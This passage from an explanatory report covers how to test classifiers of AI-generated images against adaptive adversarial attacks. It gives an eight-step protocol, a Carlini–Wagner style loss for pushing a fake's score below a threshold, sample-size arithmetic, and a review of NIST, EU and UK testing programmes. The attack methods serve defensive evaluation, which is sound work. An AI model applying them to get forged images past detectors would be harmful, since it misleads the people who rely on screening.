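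A test should alter only the fakes and report how many the classifier accepts as real, then alter only the real images and report how many it flags as fake. The two results can differ widely. Carlini and Farid had to change far more pixels to get real photographs flagged as fake than to get fakes accepted as real.

NIST's plan for testing classifiers of AI-generated images (NIST, 2025) uses separate Brier scores for real and synthetic images. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the classifier's probability and the truth. A real photograph given a 0.2 probability of being synthetic has a squared error of 0.04, while one given 0.9 has a squared error of 0.81. Because the scores are separate, good results on synthetic images cannot offset confident errors on real photographs.

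### A test protocol

The following steps adapt the advice that Carlini, Wagner and others gave in 2017 and 2019 to forensic classifiers:

1. **State what the attacker wants, knows and can do.** Specify whether one particular file must pass or any suitable one will do, and which changes would spoil it. State whether the attacker has the parameters, a public component such as CLIP, or only the verdicts, and how many uploads the service allows.
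2. **Freeze the classifier and its threshold.** Choose the threshold on real items from the intended setting, and keep those items out of the test.
3. **Measure clean and laundered performance.** Include generators absent from the training data. Recompress, resize, crop and blur real and fake items in the same way, and give both error rates for each treatment. Use the same file format for both, so that the classifier cannot succeed by recognising compression.
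4. **Attack with full access.** Use a loss on the raw score, before any conversion to a probability. Search for the smallest successful change, and also measure success at several fixed limits. Save each result as an ordinary file before scoring it.
5. **Attack without access.** Transfer examples from several substitutes, including one that shares any public component. Give query attacks only the information and number of attempts that the service would allow, and include plain repeated uploads.
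6. **Fit the attack to every processing step.** This covers face tracking, cropping, resizing, compression and any rule that combines frames or reverses a verdict. Replace steps that block the gradient, and average over random ones. Count an item as safe only if it survives every attack.
7. **Check for gradient masking.** The usual warning signs apply, including what Gilmer and colleagues call hardness inversion, where a classifier appears more robust to a stronger attacker.
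8. **Report error rates with the number of items.** Give separate results for missed fakes and accused real items, and for each generator and attack.

For the fourth step, the Carlini–Wagner loss needs only a small change to suit a single score. If f(x) is the raw score and τ the threshold on the same scale, an attack on a fake can minimise

max(f(x + δ) − τ, −κ)

With τ = 2 and κ = 0, a fake that scores 5 has a loss of 3, and the loss reaches its minimum of 0 when the score falls to 2. The attack then stops lowering the score, which avoids the overshoot of the simpler loss used in 2020. A small positive κ ensures that the score ends up below the threshold. For an attack on a real photograph, the first term becomes τ − f(x + δ).

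Sample size matters most for low false positive rates. If a classifier flags none of n real photographs as fake, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 photographs without an error. The two commercial services that Eddoubi and colleagues tested labelled all 50 real photographs correctly, which is compatible with a false positive rate of almost 6%. A classifier that catches 90 of 100 fakes could have a true positive rate from about 82% to 95%. Frames from one video, or many images from one generator, provide less information than the same number of unrelated items.

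Separate results for ordinary and attacked fakes also help when choosing between classifiers. Suppose classifier A misses 10% of ordinary fakes and all attacked ones, while B misses 30% and 50%. If a share q of fakes comes from attackers, A misses 10% + 90%·q of all fakes and B misses 30% + 20%·q. B misses fewer only if q is above about 29%. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, recommends this kind of comparison. In an example from object recognition, a hardened network was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

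### Official tests in 2026

Official testing programmes now use harder and more realistic data, but they do not clearly require an attack designed for each classifier.

NIST's 2024 overview comes closest to describing the problem. It recommends test data that reflect real use, including content made to fool classifiers. It also warns that defences have withstood one set of attacks and then failed against others, and that mainstream tests often leave out known attacks. But the overview only surveys methods and imposes no requirements.

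In NIST's 2025 image evaluation, some teams generated images and others tried to identify them. Classifier teams had to declare their threshold in their submission's filename and could not train on the test images. The NIST plan did not require adaptive attacks. Generator teams submitted their images before the classifier teams responded, which is the easier order for the classifier teams. The evaluation also measured the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 10%. At that false positive rate, if 1% of images were fake and a classifier detected 90% of them, only about 8% of the images it flagged would be fake.

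NIST's newer project, *GenAI: Deepfakes 2026*, goes further. Its organisers run adversarial attacks on synthetic images while keeping the images realistic to human viewers, and they also create face and body swaps. The project description does not mention attacks fitted to each entrant. As with RAID, failing the benchmark would be more informative than passing it.

NIST is also preparing guidelines for forensic examiners, described in *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*. They call for testing on compressed and low-quality evidence, testing on newer generators than those used in training, and reassessment as generators change. Regular reassessment makes sense because attackers and defenders keep adapting. However, the guidelines as announced measure performance by AUC and the curve it summarizes, and the announcement doesn't mention any requirement to test against adaptive attacks.

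The European Union's code of practice mainly covers how companies mark the output of their own AI systems, so a detector built for it may look for a known watermark instead of unintended traces of synthesis. Such a detector would find nothing in a forgery made with a generator that adds no mark. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the code is voluntary and sets out ways to meet the EU AI Act's transparency duties, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. It requires at least two layers of marking where necessary, because no single technique is good enough, according to the law firm Jones Day's summary, *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026).

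Companies that sign the code agree to test their marking and detection tools before putting an AI system on the market. The tools must be robust, which means they perform well under various conditions, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. A company could meet that description by testing only on a fixed set of cropped and recompressed files. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), a legal blog, companies should also keep testing their tools against evolving adversarial challenges. This is closer to adaptive testing, but it leaves open whether each company must test its detector against an attacker who knows how the detector works.

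The UK's 2024 Deepfake Detection Challenge used about two million real and synthetic items and received 17 submissions. One lesson, according to the UK government's *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, was that more realistic data would have helped. In February 2026, the government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* announced a framework for evaluating detection tools against threats such as fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse. It also described a second challenge, in which more than 350 participants spent four days identifying real, fake and partly altered media under pressure. The framework's results will set standards for industry, according to the government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*. None of these three announcements mentions adaptive attacks. If the standards also omit them, a tool could meet the standards and still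 fail against a forger who studies it.

The US Department of Homeland Security is extending its tests of remote identity verification to deepfakes and AI-generated documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*).

### What an imperfect classifier is worth

Carlini and Farid argue that a classifier makes convincing fakes harder and slower to produce even if a determined attacker can defeat it. Such a classifier might have stopped the 17-year-old who invented a congressional candidate. Gilmer and colleagues similarly argue that malware classifiers can be useful when evasion takes substantial resources or attackers have little incentive to try.

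How much a classifier adds to a forger's costs depends on the attack. Suppose a new account costs a forger £2 and the service closes it after one rejected fake. A classifier that catches 90% of fakes raises the average cost of getting one through from £2 to £20. If the forger finds a perturbation that passes 99% of the time, the cost falls back to just over £2, plus the cost of developing the attack. Once someone shares that attack as a simple program, unskilled forgers can use it too.

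Carlini and Farid also warn that a false sense of security may be worse than having no classifier, because a fake that passes gains credibility. If 1% of items are fake and the classifier has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, about 0.1% of the items that pass are fake, so passing is evidence that an item is genuine. But if forgers use an attack that cuts the true positive rate to 0.1%, as one did in 2020, about 1% of the items that pass are fake. That is about the same share as before screening, so passing is no longer a reason to trust an item.

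UK ministers rejected a ban on AI deepfakes of politicians in December 2026, saying there was no failsafe way to tell when AI had made something (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*). A service can still use an unreliable classifier to select items for human review, but it should not label the items the classifier does not select as genuine. Users who know that the service screens uploads may trust those items anyway.
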